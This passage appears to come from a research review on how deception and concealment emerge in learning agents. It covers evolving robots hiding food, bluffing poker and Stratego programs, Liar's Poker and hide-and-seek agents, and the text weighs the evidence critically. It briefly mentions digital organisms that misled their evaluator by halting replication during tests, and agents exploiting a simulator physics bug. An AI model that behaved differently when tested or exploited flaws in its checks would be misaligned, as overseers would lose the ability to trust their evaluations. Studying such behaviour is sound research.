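In the main experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. It started out random, as in the control, and then changed as follows.

| Generation | What happened |
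|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots lit up at random throughout the arena |
| 16 | Information about the food peaked at 0.12 |
| After 22 | The light carried less information than in the random-light control |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising and began to fall |
| After 52 | Robots lit up much less near the food than near the poison |
| About 50 to 100 | Information settled at a low level |

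The robots' attraction to the light kept rising for about 20 generations after the light began to carry less information. Because receivers were this slow to adapt, senders had more to gain from controlling what the light revealed.

Both experiments had the same food, crowding and selection, and differed only in whether the robots' use of their lights could evolve. In the random-light control, where it couldn't, the light stayed informative and attraction remained high. The later fall in information in the other experiment must therefore have come from changes in how the robots used their lights, not from something like a decline in their ability to find food.

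### Why some robots still lit up near food

Even after 500 generations, some robots still revealed the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near it, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. The robots also varied in their response to blue light. About a third avoided it, and slightly more than a third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

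Mitri and colleagues explain this as a feedback between senders and receivers. When most robots follow the light, a robot that lights up at the food soon attracts competitors and loses points, so selection favours robots that stay dark. As the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it, and lighting up at the food loses a robot fewer points. Selection against lighting up there then weakens, while mutation keeps producing robots that do it.

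Some invented numbers show how this can leave a stable minority. Suppose that in each generation mutation causes one robot in a hundred to start lighting up near food, and that such robots leave a share *s* fewer descendants than the others. Mutation and selection balance when the share of robots that light up near food is about

0.01 / *s*.

If the robots strongly follow the light and *s* is 0.5, 2% of robots will light up near food. If they mostly ignore it and *s* is 0.05, 20% will.

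The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up near food a third less often, as expected if mutation was maintaining the behaviour. But the light carried as much information as before, because with fewer harmful mutations, more robots gathered at the food, which made up for the lower rate of lighting.

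### Concealment or false signals?

The 2009 study shows concealment, because the robots stopped lighting up near food. The 2007 paper made a stronger claim, describing the same treatment as "deceptive signaling" and proposing that robots had evolved to light up far from the food because this reduced competition near it. That would be a false signal, since receivers had originally evolved to approach the light because it was stronger near food.

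Mitri later revised this interpretation in a thesis, concluding after a more detailed analysis of the treatment that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information. The 2009 paper likewise describes a fall in lighting that was greater near the food than elsewhere, not a new signal at the poison. The robots that scored best on average were also slightly attracted to blue light. If the light had mostly lured robots away from food, those that avoided it would probably have done better.

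However, this doesn't fully explain why colonies scored lower with lights than without them. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to the light, which averaged a score of 0.01 when the best-scoring group averaged 0.29. (A score of 1 means spending the entire trial at the food.) Such a small group can lower the overall average by only about

0.023 × (0.29 − 0.01) = 0.006,

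or roughly 2%. The actual loss was 4.7%, so something else must have contributed.

Lights away from the food may have drawn some robots in the wrong direction, but they would count as false signals only if they also benefited the robots that sent them. Mitri and colleagues measured the selection pressure on lighting up near food, but not whether a robot gained by lighting up elsewhere. One could test this by preventing some robots from lighting up away from the food and checking whether their scores fell. Without such a test, the evidence for concealment is much stronger than the evidence for false signals.

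Press accounts mostly ignored the distinction. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) described robots that learnt to trick "outsiders", although the robots could not tell relatives from strangers. Abrams covered the 2007 study for Discover magazine in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, accurately described how the robots came to hide the food, but the headline suggested more active deception. On the forum Slashdot, garlicnation's *Robots Learn To Lie* passed on a Gizmodo report about "lying cheats" that sent other robots to their "battery-death". In the experiment, a robot that reached the poison lost points but could drive away again.

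### Honesty rises with relatedness

The 2007 experiment compared only two cases, clones and unrelated robots. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested five levels of relatedness in groups of eight, with 30 separate populations at each level. The program always selected individual robots.

They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. For example, a group might contain three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose a sender and a different robot as receiver. The two are clones in

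3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14

of these, so relatedness is 14/56, or 0.25. Other mixtures gave 0.54 and 0.75.

Hamilton's rule, a principle from evolutionary biology, predicts that relatedness should matter. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, states it as a comparison between the cost of helping and the benefit to the recipient multiplied by relatedness. If *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost, helping evolves when

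*rb* > *c*.

Suppose a robot loses 20 points by revealing the food, and the others gain 50 points in total. The robot should light up if relatedness, *r*, is greater than 20/50, or 0.4. With these invented numbers, groups with a relatedness of 0.54 would reveal the food and groups with 0.25 would hide it.

As relatedness rose, robots gradually lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere, which made the light a more reliable guide to it. The correlation between relatedness and reliability was 0.58. Performance also improved as relatedness rose to 0.75, but did not differ significantly between 0.75 and 1.

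Mitri and colleagues found good evidence that relatedness improved the robots' performance by making communication more honest. They evolved robots that could light up but couldn't see blue light, and among these, relatedness had no significant effect on performance. If relatedness had made robots better at finding food even without signals, it should have helped these robots too.

The same control is relevant to whether unrelated robots misled one another. At a relatedness of zero, robots that could see the light scored significantly lower than robots that couldn't. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to selection removing useful information from the light when others could see it. But robots that couldn't see the light had no access to that information either, so its removal doesn't explain why the sighted robots did worse. Mitri's thesis defines a signal as deceptive if it leaves receivers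 worse off than if they had not perceived it. By that standard the light was deceptive on average, even though concealment better describes how the senders' behaviour evolved.

The amount of signalling was a poor measure of honesty, because a count of flashes doesn't show where they occurred. Relatedness had no significant correlation with how often robots lit up. In groups of clones, lighting up more often correlated strongly with better performance (0.88), while unrelated groups that lit up more often tended to do worse (−0.49).

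Mitri and colleagues also ran a version in which robots lost 0.04 points for each step with the light on. Relatedness affected reliability and performance in much the same way as before, so a small penalty that was the same for every sender didn't replace relatedness as a source of honesty. In the university-degree example, by contrast, the cost differed between senders.

The 2011 study repeats the main pattern with smaller groups and less space at the food, but it comes from the same laboratories, so it is not an independent replication. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, a 2016 study of simulated robots in pairs, supports parts of the explanation, although it concerns helping rather than signalling. Unrelated partners evolved to help each other less than they would have by chance, while clones evolved to help often.

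Bacteria are a closer parallel, since they release chemical signals to coordinate activities that benefit the group. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports an evolution experiment with living bacteria. Populations that evolved at lower relatedness showed less activity in a gene involved in making the signal and produced less of an enzyme that the signal helps to regulate. As with the robots, a conflict of interest weakened communication without individuals needing to understand one another.

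### What the experimenters built in

The Lausanne experiments isolated causes with a degree of control that biologists rarely have over living animals. The robots had the same bodies, arena and scoring whether or not they became honest, and changing relatedness or the level of selection was enough to change what evolved. Tests with disabled lights, random lights and robots blind to blue light helped separate the effects of communication from those of ordinary improvement at finding food.

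The experiments provide less evidence about how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. Winfield notes that evolutionary robotics uses artificial selection, usually in a sparse environment, and begins with robots that people have already designed. Winfield gives the example of swimming robots that could evolve a better backbone but could not have evolved a backbone in the first place. Similarly, the Lausanne robots did not have to evolve lights or eyes to see them. Simulations also leave out details of the real world, although the transfer to physical robots in the 2007 study makes this less of a concern.

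The experimenters also created the conflict by making the food source too small for all the robots. No one showed the robots how to conceal the food, but concealment required only a few changes to their neural network weights. The robots misled only one another, unlike the digital organisms discussed later, which misled their evaluator by stopping replication when it tested them.

Later work suggests that agents can leak information even when they make little use of a channel built for them. Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, evolved pairs of simulated agents that moved around a circle with five possible feeding sites. Only the sender could detect food, and it could signal to the receiver only when both were in their nest. The experimenters gave the sender a signal of adjustable strength and expected it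 to use different strengths for different sites.

The agents relied on the timing of the signal rather than its strength. A sender that found food close to the nest returned sooner, so its arrival time was an accidental cue to the food's location, and receivers evolved to use it. Performance hardly changed when Bernard and colleagues fixed the signal at one strength, but it fell in 38 of the 40 populations when they altered the signal's start time.

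In another experiment, Bernard and colleagues removed the timing cue by making the senders move at a constant speed. The agents then evolved to communicate through signal strength, which worked slightly better but took 42 times as many generations on average to get started. Evolution had settled on timing because it was available first, just as the Lausanne robots had begun to follow one another's random lights.

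These senders had no reason to hide anything, because each sender shared a score with its receiver based on how long the receiver spent at the food. If the two had been competing for the food, the sender's easiest way to mislead the receiver might have been to change when it came home.

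## Poker and Stratego programs that taught themselves to bluff

Several game-playing programs have learnt to bluff by playing against themselves, without recorded human games to copy. The best known are Pluribus, which beat professional poker players in 2019, and DeepNash and Ataraxos, which play the board game Stratego. These programs provide evidence on whether a program that starts from random moves will find the bluffs prescribed by game theory, which the theory alone doesn't settle. They are also far more capable than the Lausanne robots, and their opponents included some of the best human players.

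### How regret produces a bluff

Most strong poker programs learn by *counterfactual regret minimization*. The program plays every seat at the table and calculates how much better each player would have done with a different action. This difference is called the player's regret. The program can calculate it because it controls all the players, so it can work out how they would have responded, even in hands that were never played.

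In its simplest form, the method works as follows.

1. Every player starts by choosing among the available actions at random.
2. For each decision, the program calculates the average result of each action, given how everyone currently plays.
3. It subtracts the average result of the player's current strategy. What remains is the regret for that action, which the program adds to the action's total from earlier rounds.
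4. In the next round, the player chooses only among actions with a positive total, in proportion to those totals.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times. Its final strategy is the average of all the strategies it used along the way.

Kuhn's three-card game is small enough to follow this by hand. Suppose player one has a jack, which loses to both of the other cards. In the first round, both players do everything half the time. If player one bets, player two folds half the time, even with a king, so betting averages

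½(+1) + ½(−2) = −0.5 chips.

If player one checks, half the time player two also checks, and player one loses one chip. The other half of the time player two bets. Player one then folds or calls at random, losing one chip or two. Checking therefore averages

½(−1) + ½(−1.5) = −1.25 chips.

Player one's current strategy, an even mix of betting and checking, averages −0.875. The regret for betting is −0.5 − (−0.875) = +0.375, and the regret for checking is −0.375. Only betting has positive total regret, so player one bets every jack in the second round.

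But player two has been learning too, and now calls with every queen and king. Player one bets the jack and loses two chips, when checking would have lost only one, since player one has learnt to fold a jack when player two bets. The regret for checking this round is +1, and the regret for betting is zero because player one bet.

| Round | Average result of betting | Average result of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking | Jacks player one will bet next round |
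|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 | 100% |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.625 | 37.5% |

Player one bets 50% of its jacks in the first round, 100% in the second and 37.5% in the third. This bluff becomes more common because it beats an opponent who folds too often, and less common once that opponent begins to call.

The strategy can keep swinging like this for a long time, so the last step takes an average. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in two-player zero-sum games the average converges to a Nash equilibrium. Player two bluffs in every equilibrium of Kuhn's game, so given enough rounds the method will learn to bluff as player two, although none of the five steps refers to bluffing or to the other player's beliefs.

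### Pluribus and the hands it does not hold

Texas hold'em is much larger than Kuhn's game. Each player has two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages, with four rounds of betting. Brown and Sandholm note that every competitive program for the game in the six years before theirs used some version of counterfactual regret minimization. Cepheus, a 2015 University of Alberta program, came extremely close to an equilibrium in two-player "limit" hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet.

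In 2017, Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm, beat top professionals in the two-player game without that limit. Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Libratus often made "overbets", bets larger than the pot. Human players usually size their bets in relation to the pot, and they struggled to decide whether an overbet was a bluff. Their doubt was reasonable, because by Ferguson and Ferguson's formula bluffs should make up a third of pot-sized bets but two-fifths of bets at twice the pot.

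Pluribus extended this line of work to six players. It started with random play and used no data from human games or earlier programs. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on a single 64-core server, at a cost Brown and Sandholm put at about $144. The program could not examine every possible hand, so it played out a sample, reviewing each of one player's decisions and trying the alternatives. It also gave less weight to the earliest rounds of training. If round *T* has weight *T*, then after 1,000 rounds the first one makes up about 1/500,000 of the total instead of 1/1,000, so habits that worked against random opponents soon lose their influence.

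During a match, Pluribus mostly uses this strategy as a starting point and searches for a better one as the hand develops. Chess programs search by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position, but this fails when players have hidden information. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes its opponent will choose evenly among the three, every choice averages zero and the program might as well always play rock, but the opponent would soon switch to paper. Pluribus avoids this by assuming each player may switch among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the basic strategy, and the other three fold more, call more or raise more.

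Pluribus also keeps its bets from revealing its cards. It tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current point with each hand it could hold, calculates a strategy that covers all of those hands, and only then looks up the action for the cards it actually has.

In a hypothetical hand, the pot is $100, the last card is on the table, and Pluribus can bet $100 or check. Given the betting so far, it would have an unbeatable hand 60% of the time and a worthless one 40% of the time. Because the bet equals the pot, a third of its bets should be bluffs. Out of every 100 such hands, Pluribus should therefore bet all 60 unbeatable ones and 30 of the 40 worthless ones.

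Now suppose the earlier betting had made strong hands less likely, so that the split was 20% to 80%. To keep the same ratio, Pluribus should bluff with only 10 of the 80 worthless hands. With the same two cards, it would bluff 75% of the time in the first case and 12.5% in the second. The rates differ only because of the other hands Pluribus could be holding, as far as the opponent can tell.

This is closer to a model of another player's beliefs than anything in the Lausanne robots. But Brown and Sandholm programmed this part to make Pluribus unpredictable. They also decided how to group similar hands and allowed the program between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Pluribus learnt from self-play which hands to bluff with and how often, using a method that its designers knew would favour balanced play.

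#### Results against professionals

In 2019, Pluribus played 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Five of them at a time sat at a table with the program, and they played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, or $4.80 a hand if the big blind is $100. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played one professional at a time for another 10,000 hands and won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

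Brown and Sandholm also compared Pluribus's play with human custom. Early in training it sometimes "limped", entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising. It gradually stopped doing so except in the one seat where the rules make limping cheaper, which matches what good players already believed. However, it made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals did. A donk bet is a bet that opens a betting round, made by a player who ended the previous round with a call, and players traditionally regard it as a mistake. A program that had imitated human experts would have learnt to avoid donk bets, so their frequency supports the account that Pluribus learnt without human examples. It isn't evidence of bluffing, though, because a player can make a donk bet with a strong hand as well as a weak one.

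The experiment measured winnings, not bluffs. A program could hardly beat professionals at no-limit poker without bluffing, since they would fold whenever it bet. We can therefore infer from the result that Pluribus bluffed, but not how often or with which hands.

### Counting bluffs in a smaller game

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) counted bluffs in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*. In Leduc hold'em, two players have one private card each and share one public card, which the dealer reveals between two rounds of betting. A pair beats any unpaired card. The game is usually played with six cards, but the researchers used a full 52-card deck.

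The study compared counterfactual regret minimization with a deep Q-network, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The two agents trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for evaluation.

To count bluffs in the evaluation games, Začiragić and colleagues used two definitions:

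- **Simple threshold.** Any raise with a card below a ten that doesn't form a pair is a bluff.
- **Statistical definition.** A raise is a bluff if the hand is weaker than the hands with which players usually raise in that situation, and if raising has a better expected result than checking or calling.

The second definition is closer to what the word means, but harder to apply. They approximated it by comparing each hand with the average strength of the hands players had raised with. In situations where more than 70% of raises came from pairs, they counted every raise without a pair as misrepresenting the hand.

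Both agents bluffed often by either definition. The regret-minimizing agent attempted more bluffs, but a similar share of each agent's bluffs made the opponent fold immediately.

| Agent | Success rate, simple threshold | Success rate, statistical definition |
|---|---|---|
| Regret minimization | 36% | 37% |
| Deep Q-network | 34% | 39% |

The Q-network is more informative than regret minimization, which is designed to approach an equilibrium that includes bluffing. The Q-network only repeats what has earned chips, and it has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium in a game with hidden cards. It still raised with weak hands, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to produce bluffing when the game rewards it.

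The counts of bluffs are less reliable. A raise with a nine before the public card appears is a bluff by the simple threshold, but a nine beats at least 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could have, so raising with it hardly misrepresents the hand. The regret-minimizing agent's "bluffs" by this threshold peaked at the high end of the range, from seven to nine, while those by the statistical definition peaked from five to seven.

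The success rate also doesn't show whether the bluffs made money, because 36% could be profitable in some situations and lose chips in others. After the public card, a raise costs four chips. If a called bluff always loses, a bluff into a pot of four chips has to work half the time to break even, while a bluff into a pot of eight has to work a third of the time. A bluff before the public card can also win after a call, if the player's card then makes a pair.

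Začiragić and colleagues acknowledge that the training was short. Regret minimization usually needs millions of rounds to get near an equilibrium, and the agents' win rates were still fluctuating. Each agent also faced only the other, so its success rate measures how often that one opponent folds, and the similar percentages may reflect this particular pairing. They suggest that bluffing arises from the game rather than the algorithm. The results fit that view, but they are not independent tests of it because the two agents learnt from each other.

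### Solly and Liar's Poker

Liar's Poker, a bidding game once popular on Wall Street, is another way to compare a program's bluffing with people's. Each player has a row of hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit occurs across all hands. The next player must either make a higher bid or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can either let the bid stand, winning or losing one unit against each opponent, or make a single higher "rebid".

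Suppose three players have three digits each, all between 1 and 3. A player with only one 3 bids "four 3s". The bid is true only if the other six digits include at least three more 3s, which happens about 32% of the time. But if the next player believes the bid and raises it, the first player no longer has to defend it, even if it was false.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly on small versions of this game. Solly learnt through self-play, using a modified version of the algorithm DeepMind developed for DeepNash. Its human opponents were seven veterans of the game, several of whom had played at the investment bank Salomon Brothers in the 1980s.

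In three-player games against two of these veterans at a time, Solly won 54% of 100 hands. It gained an average of 0.17 units per hand with a standard error of 0.15, so Dewey and colleagues could not rule out that it was only as good as the veterans. They also trained other agents specifically to exploit Solly, and those agents won about 0.25 units per round.

Solly differed most clearly from the human players in rebidding. It rebid in about 33% of the three-player hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as more frequent bluffing and note that it goes against what experienced players considered the best strategy. *Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans*, a conference abstract about the same program, describes its bidding strategies as novel.

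However, a rebid is not always a bluff. Dewey and colleagues say it is especially useful with a strong hand, because the first bid can draw out a challenge and the second can then make the first seem like a bluff. A player with a weak hand can use the same move to escape from a losing bid. The 33% therefore includes rebids with strong hands, so the share that are bluffs must be lower.

Solly also played 1,000 hands against each of two older OpenAI language models, winning 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. The language models calculated the odds, bid accordingly, and generally played as if nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never used the rebid. In this game, the language models, which had learnt from human text, bluffed less than Solly, which had been trained without any. Dewey and colleagues could only speculate about the reason, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that human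 examples are the main source of bluffing.

### How DeepNash learned Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and there are more than 10³³ ways to do it, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. The goal is to capture the other player's flag. Most of the pieces have ranks, and an opponent can see where a piece is but not what it is. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal them and the lower rank leaves the board. The spy, the weakest movable piece, can capture the strongest piece, the 10, but only if the spy attacks.

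*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learnt both to arrange its pieces and to move them through self-play, without human demonstrations.

Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in games like this. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner may shift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock as each choice beats the last. DeepNash avoids this by repeating three steps.

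First, the method changes the rewards. The agent pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than a reference strategy does, and gains when its opponent strays from the reference. For an action *a*, the agent's own penalty is

*η* × ln(*π*(*a*) / *π*ref(*a*)),

where *π*(*a*) is the agent's current probability of choosing the action, *π*ref(*a*) is the reference probability, and *η* sets the strength of the penalty. If *η* is 0.2 and the agent doubles the probability of some move, it pays 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, whenever it makes that move.

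Second, the agent trains on these altered rewards until its strategy stops changing. The strategy can settle because the penalty damps the cycles. Third, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method with matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time. The researchers started from a reference strategy of 99.9% heads. After the first cycle, one player chose heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%, and repeated cycles bring both closer to 50%. Because Stratego is a much larger game, DeepNash used a neural network to approximate the same steps.

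DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the games website Gravon in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. Human knowledge entered its development through Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and co-author of the paper, who helped find weaknesses in successive versions. The team used this feedback to improve the agent. De Boer did not supply games for it to imitate, but he may have influenced which versions the team kept.

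### A scout that chased an 8

Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from the Gravon matches. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed scout, ranked only 2. A player would normally do this with a 9 or a 10, because the 8 could capture anything weaker. The opponent apparently concluded that the piece was the 10 and led it towards a spy. The spy attacked the scout and lost.

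In another match, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 as if it were a weak piece. The opponent, apparently taking the advance for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. These two bluffs support each other. If players never advanced with weak pieces, nobody would attack an unknown piece that advanced, and a 10 could not pass for a weak one.

In a third, more elaborate example, DeepNash moved a scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would move a spy. A few moves later, this allowed its 7 to capture a 5 that might otherwise have taken the scout and exposed the bluff.

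All three fit the definition of a bluff, at least as Perolat and colleagues interpret them. DeepNash also concealed its pieces. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its strategy gave this move no weight, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another match it had lost a 7 and an 8, but none of its remaining pieces had been exposed, while its opponent had revealed a 10, a 9, an 8 and two 7s. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it went on to win.

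Perolat and colleagues caution that they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the behaviour as a human observer might interpret it. DeepNash does not explicitly estimate what its opponent's hidden pieces are, or what the opponent believes about DeepNash's pieces. Its neural network might represent something of the kind internally, but the matches are evidence only of functional deception.

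We also have to infer what the opponents believed. Someone who attacks an unknown piece with an 8 may have expected a weaker piece or may have been gambling. Perolat and colleagues do not report interviewing these players about what they thought.

### Ataraxos and bluffs that people consider too risky

Ataraxos is a stronger Stratego program that also learnt from scratch. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, tested it in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

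One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Early in training, a penalty keeps the moves close to random and the networks change quickly. As play improves, the penalty weakens and the changes become smaller. As with DeepNash, this prevents self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000, compared with the $3 million or more that Sokota and colleagues estimate for DeepNash.

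They also question how strong DeepNash's human opponents were. By 2022 most good players had left Gravon, and those who remained did not know that they were facing a program. This weakens the claim that DeepNash was an expert player, and bluffs that fooled casual online players might fail against a champion.

Ataraxos uses a third network to guess which pieces its opponent is hiding. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements, plays out about 1,000 continuations, and adjusts its choice. This network predicts only the opponent's pieces, but the program's inputs also include a rough estimate of how likely each of its own pieces is to be of each type from the opponent's point of view. Other inputs record whether a piece has ever threatened, fled from or declined to attack an enemy piece of a given rank, for example whether a scout has chased an 8. Sokota and colleagues thus gave Ataraxos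 the information it needed to keep up a false impression, but it had to learn for itself whether doing so would win games.

The paper's supplement describes Ataraxos's style based on players' comments. They said it moves its pieces in ways that make them hard to identify. It uses certain bluffs less than people do, but also uses others that people consider too risky. It arranges its pieces less predictably than people do, and surrounds its flag with bombs only about two-thirds of the time. Players also found it unusually lucky, as its gambles seemed to pay off and its opponents seemed to make moves that suited it.

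These comments suggest that the program doesn't simply bluff the way humans do. But they are impressions and don't include a count of either kind of bluff. Players who keep losing to a program may remember its successful gambles better than its failed ones.

### From chosen examples to measurements

Pluribus, Solly, DeepNash and Ataraxos all trained without human games, and they play differently from humans in ways that copying would not explain. In poker, though, the designers chose methods that lead towards an equilibrium already known to include bluffing.

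The evidence about the bluffs themselves is weaker. The Stratego examples are moments that researchers or players found striking, and a few of these from dozens of matches don't establish a pattern. A program that moves its pieces partly at random will sometimes chase an 8 with a scout by accident, and people notice the times when this works.

Researchers could test for bluffing directly by taking a position in which an unknown piece can chase an 8, changing only that piece's hidden identity, and recording how often the program chases. Suppose it chases 60% of the time with a 10 and 20% of the time with a scout. If the piece were equally likely to be either, one chase in four would be a bluff. Researchers could then prevent the program from chasing with a scout and see whether it wins less often. If it does, that would show that the bluff helps the program win, which is the part of the definition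 that an anecdote can't establish. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so it is too late to run these tests on it.

The experiments also can't show whether these programs would mislead someone who had a right to expect honesty, because poker and Stratego permit bluffing and their players expect it. Whether a permitted bluff should count as deception is a separate question. The programs have no way to mislead such a person, because they can only bet, bid or move a piece, and can't make promises as programs for the negotiation game Diplomacy can.

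### The same approach in a cooperative game

The 2026 revision of the Ataraxos paper also covers Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores by playing cards in the right order, and players can give one another a limited number of hints, such as pointing out which of a partner's cards are 1s. Sokota and colleagues trained agents for teams of two to five with the same general approach they had used for Stratego, including self-play and search.

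Hanabi has hidden information but no conflict of interest. If a hint leads a partner to play the wrong card, both players lose equally, so training will make that hint less common. In Stratego, an opponent's mistake helps the program as much as a good move of its own, so training makes the moves that cause such mistakes more common.

The rules of Hanabi require hints to be literally true, so agents could mislead each other only through what a hint implies. Self-play teams may develop their own conventions, such as pointing out a 1 to tell the partner to discard some other card. A stranger who joined the team could easily misunderstand such a hint, but this would not be deception, because the team gains nothing from the mistake.

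## Hide-and-seek and hidden-role experiments with learning agents

Agents in many simulated worlds can run, build, shoot or send messages, so deception is one of several ways to win. These worlds fall between Hanabi, where players have no reason to mislead their partners, and poker, where a player with a bad hand can win only if the others fold. Most of the agents described here learnt from scratch by reinforcement learning.

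### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The simulated arena contained walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

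At each step, the hiders got a reward of +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so agents got no points for using the boxes and ramps.

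Six strategies appeared, most of them an answer to the one before.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run and seekers chase | Early in training | Hiders get behind walls and objects |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | About 25 million | The shelter blocks the seekers' view |
| Seekers use ramps | About 100 million | They climb over the shelter's walls |
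| Hiders lock the ramps at the arena's edge | About 110 million | Seekers can't bring a ramp to the shelter |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | About 380 million | They climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | Later still | Seekers have nothing to ride |

Hiding behind a wall or in a shelter is concealment, because it withholds the hiders' position from seekers who would use it. But a shelter stands in plain view and doesn't create a false impression. A seeker that has worked out who is inside still can't see them. Locking a ramp takes away a tool, and it works even if the seekers know where the hiders are. Seekers can surf on a box because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box can grip it and move both. This exploits an error in the simulated physics and doesn't depend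 on what the hiders believe.

None of the six strategies uses a decoy. If the hiders built an empty shelter in one corner and hid behind a wall in another, the seekers might spend the game trying to get into the shelter. The hiders didn't learn to do this, probably because they had little to gain from it. As long as a shelter holds, they score the same whether or not the seekers know where they are.

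In a variant of the game, seekers scored by collecting food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Hide-and-seek is therefore not a case of AI learning to lie. The agents could not send messages, and they beat their opponents with physical strategies. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) quotes Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as "false communication that benefits the communicator", which none of the six strategies meets. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) lists hide-and-seek among earlier environments that explore cooperation between teammates.

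The study is also only weak evidence that such agents would never use decoys. In arenas without interior walls, only two or four of the strategies appeared, and agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps. A strategy missing from this experiment might appear in a richer world or after more training.

### When an opponent has to guess

Misleading behaviour did appear in an earlier simulation where the opponent's beliefs mattered more. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) called the task "physical deception". A team of agents and a lone adversary move around a plane with several landmarks, one of which is the target. Only the team has information about which landmark it is, so the adversary has to infer the target from where the team's agents go.

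*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), which trained new agents on a version of this task, gives the rewards as a formula. If *d* is the distance from the target to the nearest team member, and *D* is the distance from the target to the adversary, then

team's reward: *D* − *d*
adversary's reward: −*D*.

Suppose there are two landmarks 10 units apart and two team members. If one member goes to the target and the other wanders off, the adversary can follow the first, and the team's reward is 0 − 0 = 0. If each member stands at a different landmark, the adversary has to guess. It ends up at the target half the time and 10 units away the other half, so the team's reward averages 5.

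The agents found this solution: with two landmarks, the team in Lowe and colleagues' experiment covered both about 94% of the time. The agent at the wrong landmark contributes nothing to *d*, because only the nearest team member counts, so it can help only by affecting where the adversary goes. This is functional deception, even though the formula contains only distances. It is closer to concealment than to a false signal, because the team's positions together don't single out either landmark.

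The adversary failed partly because it was weak. An adversary trained with a simpler algorithm reached the target only 16% of the time, although picking a landmark at random would have succeeded half the time.

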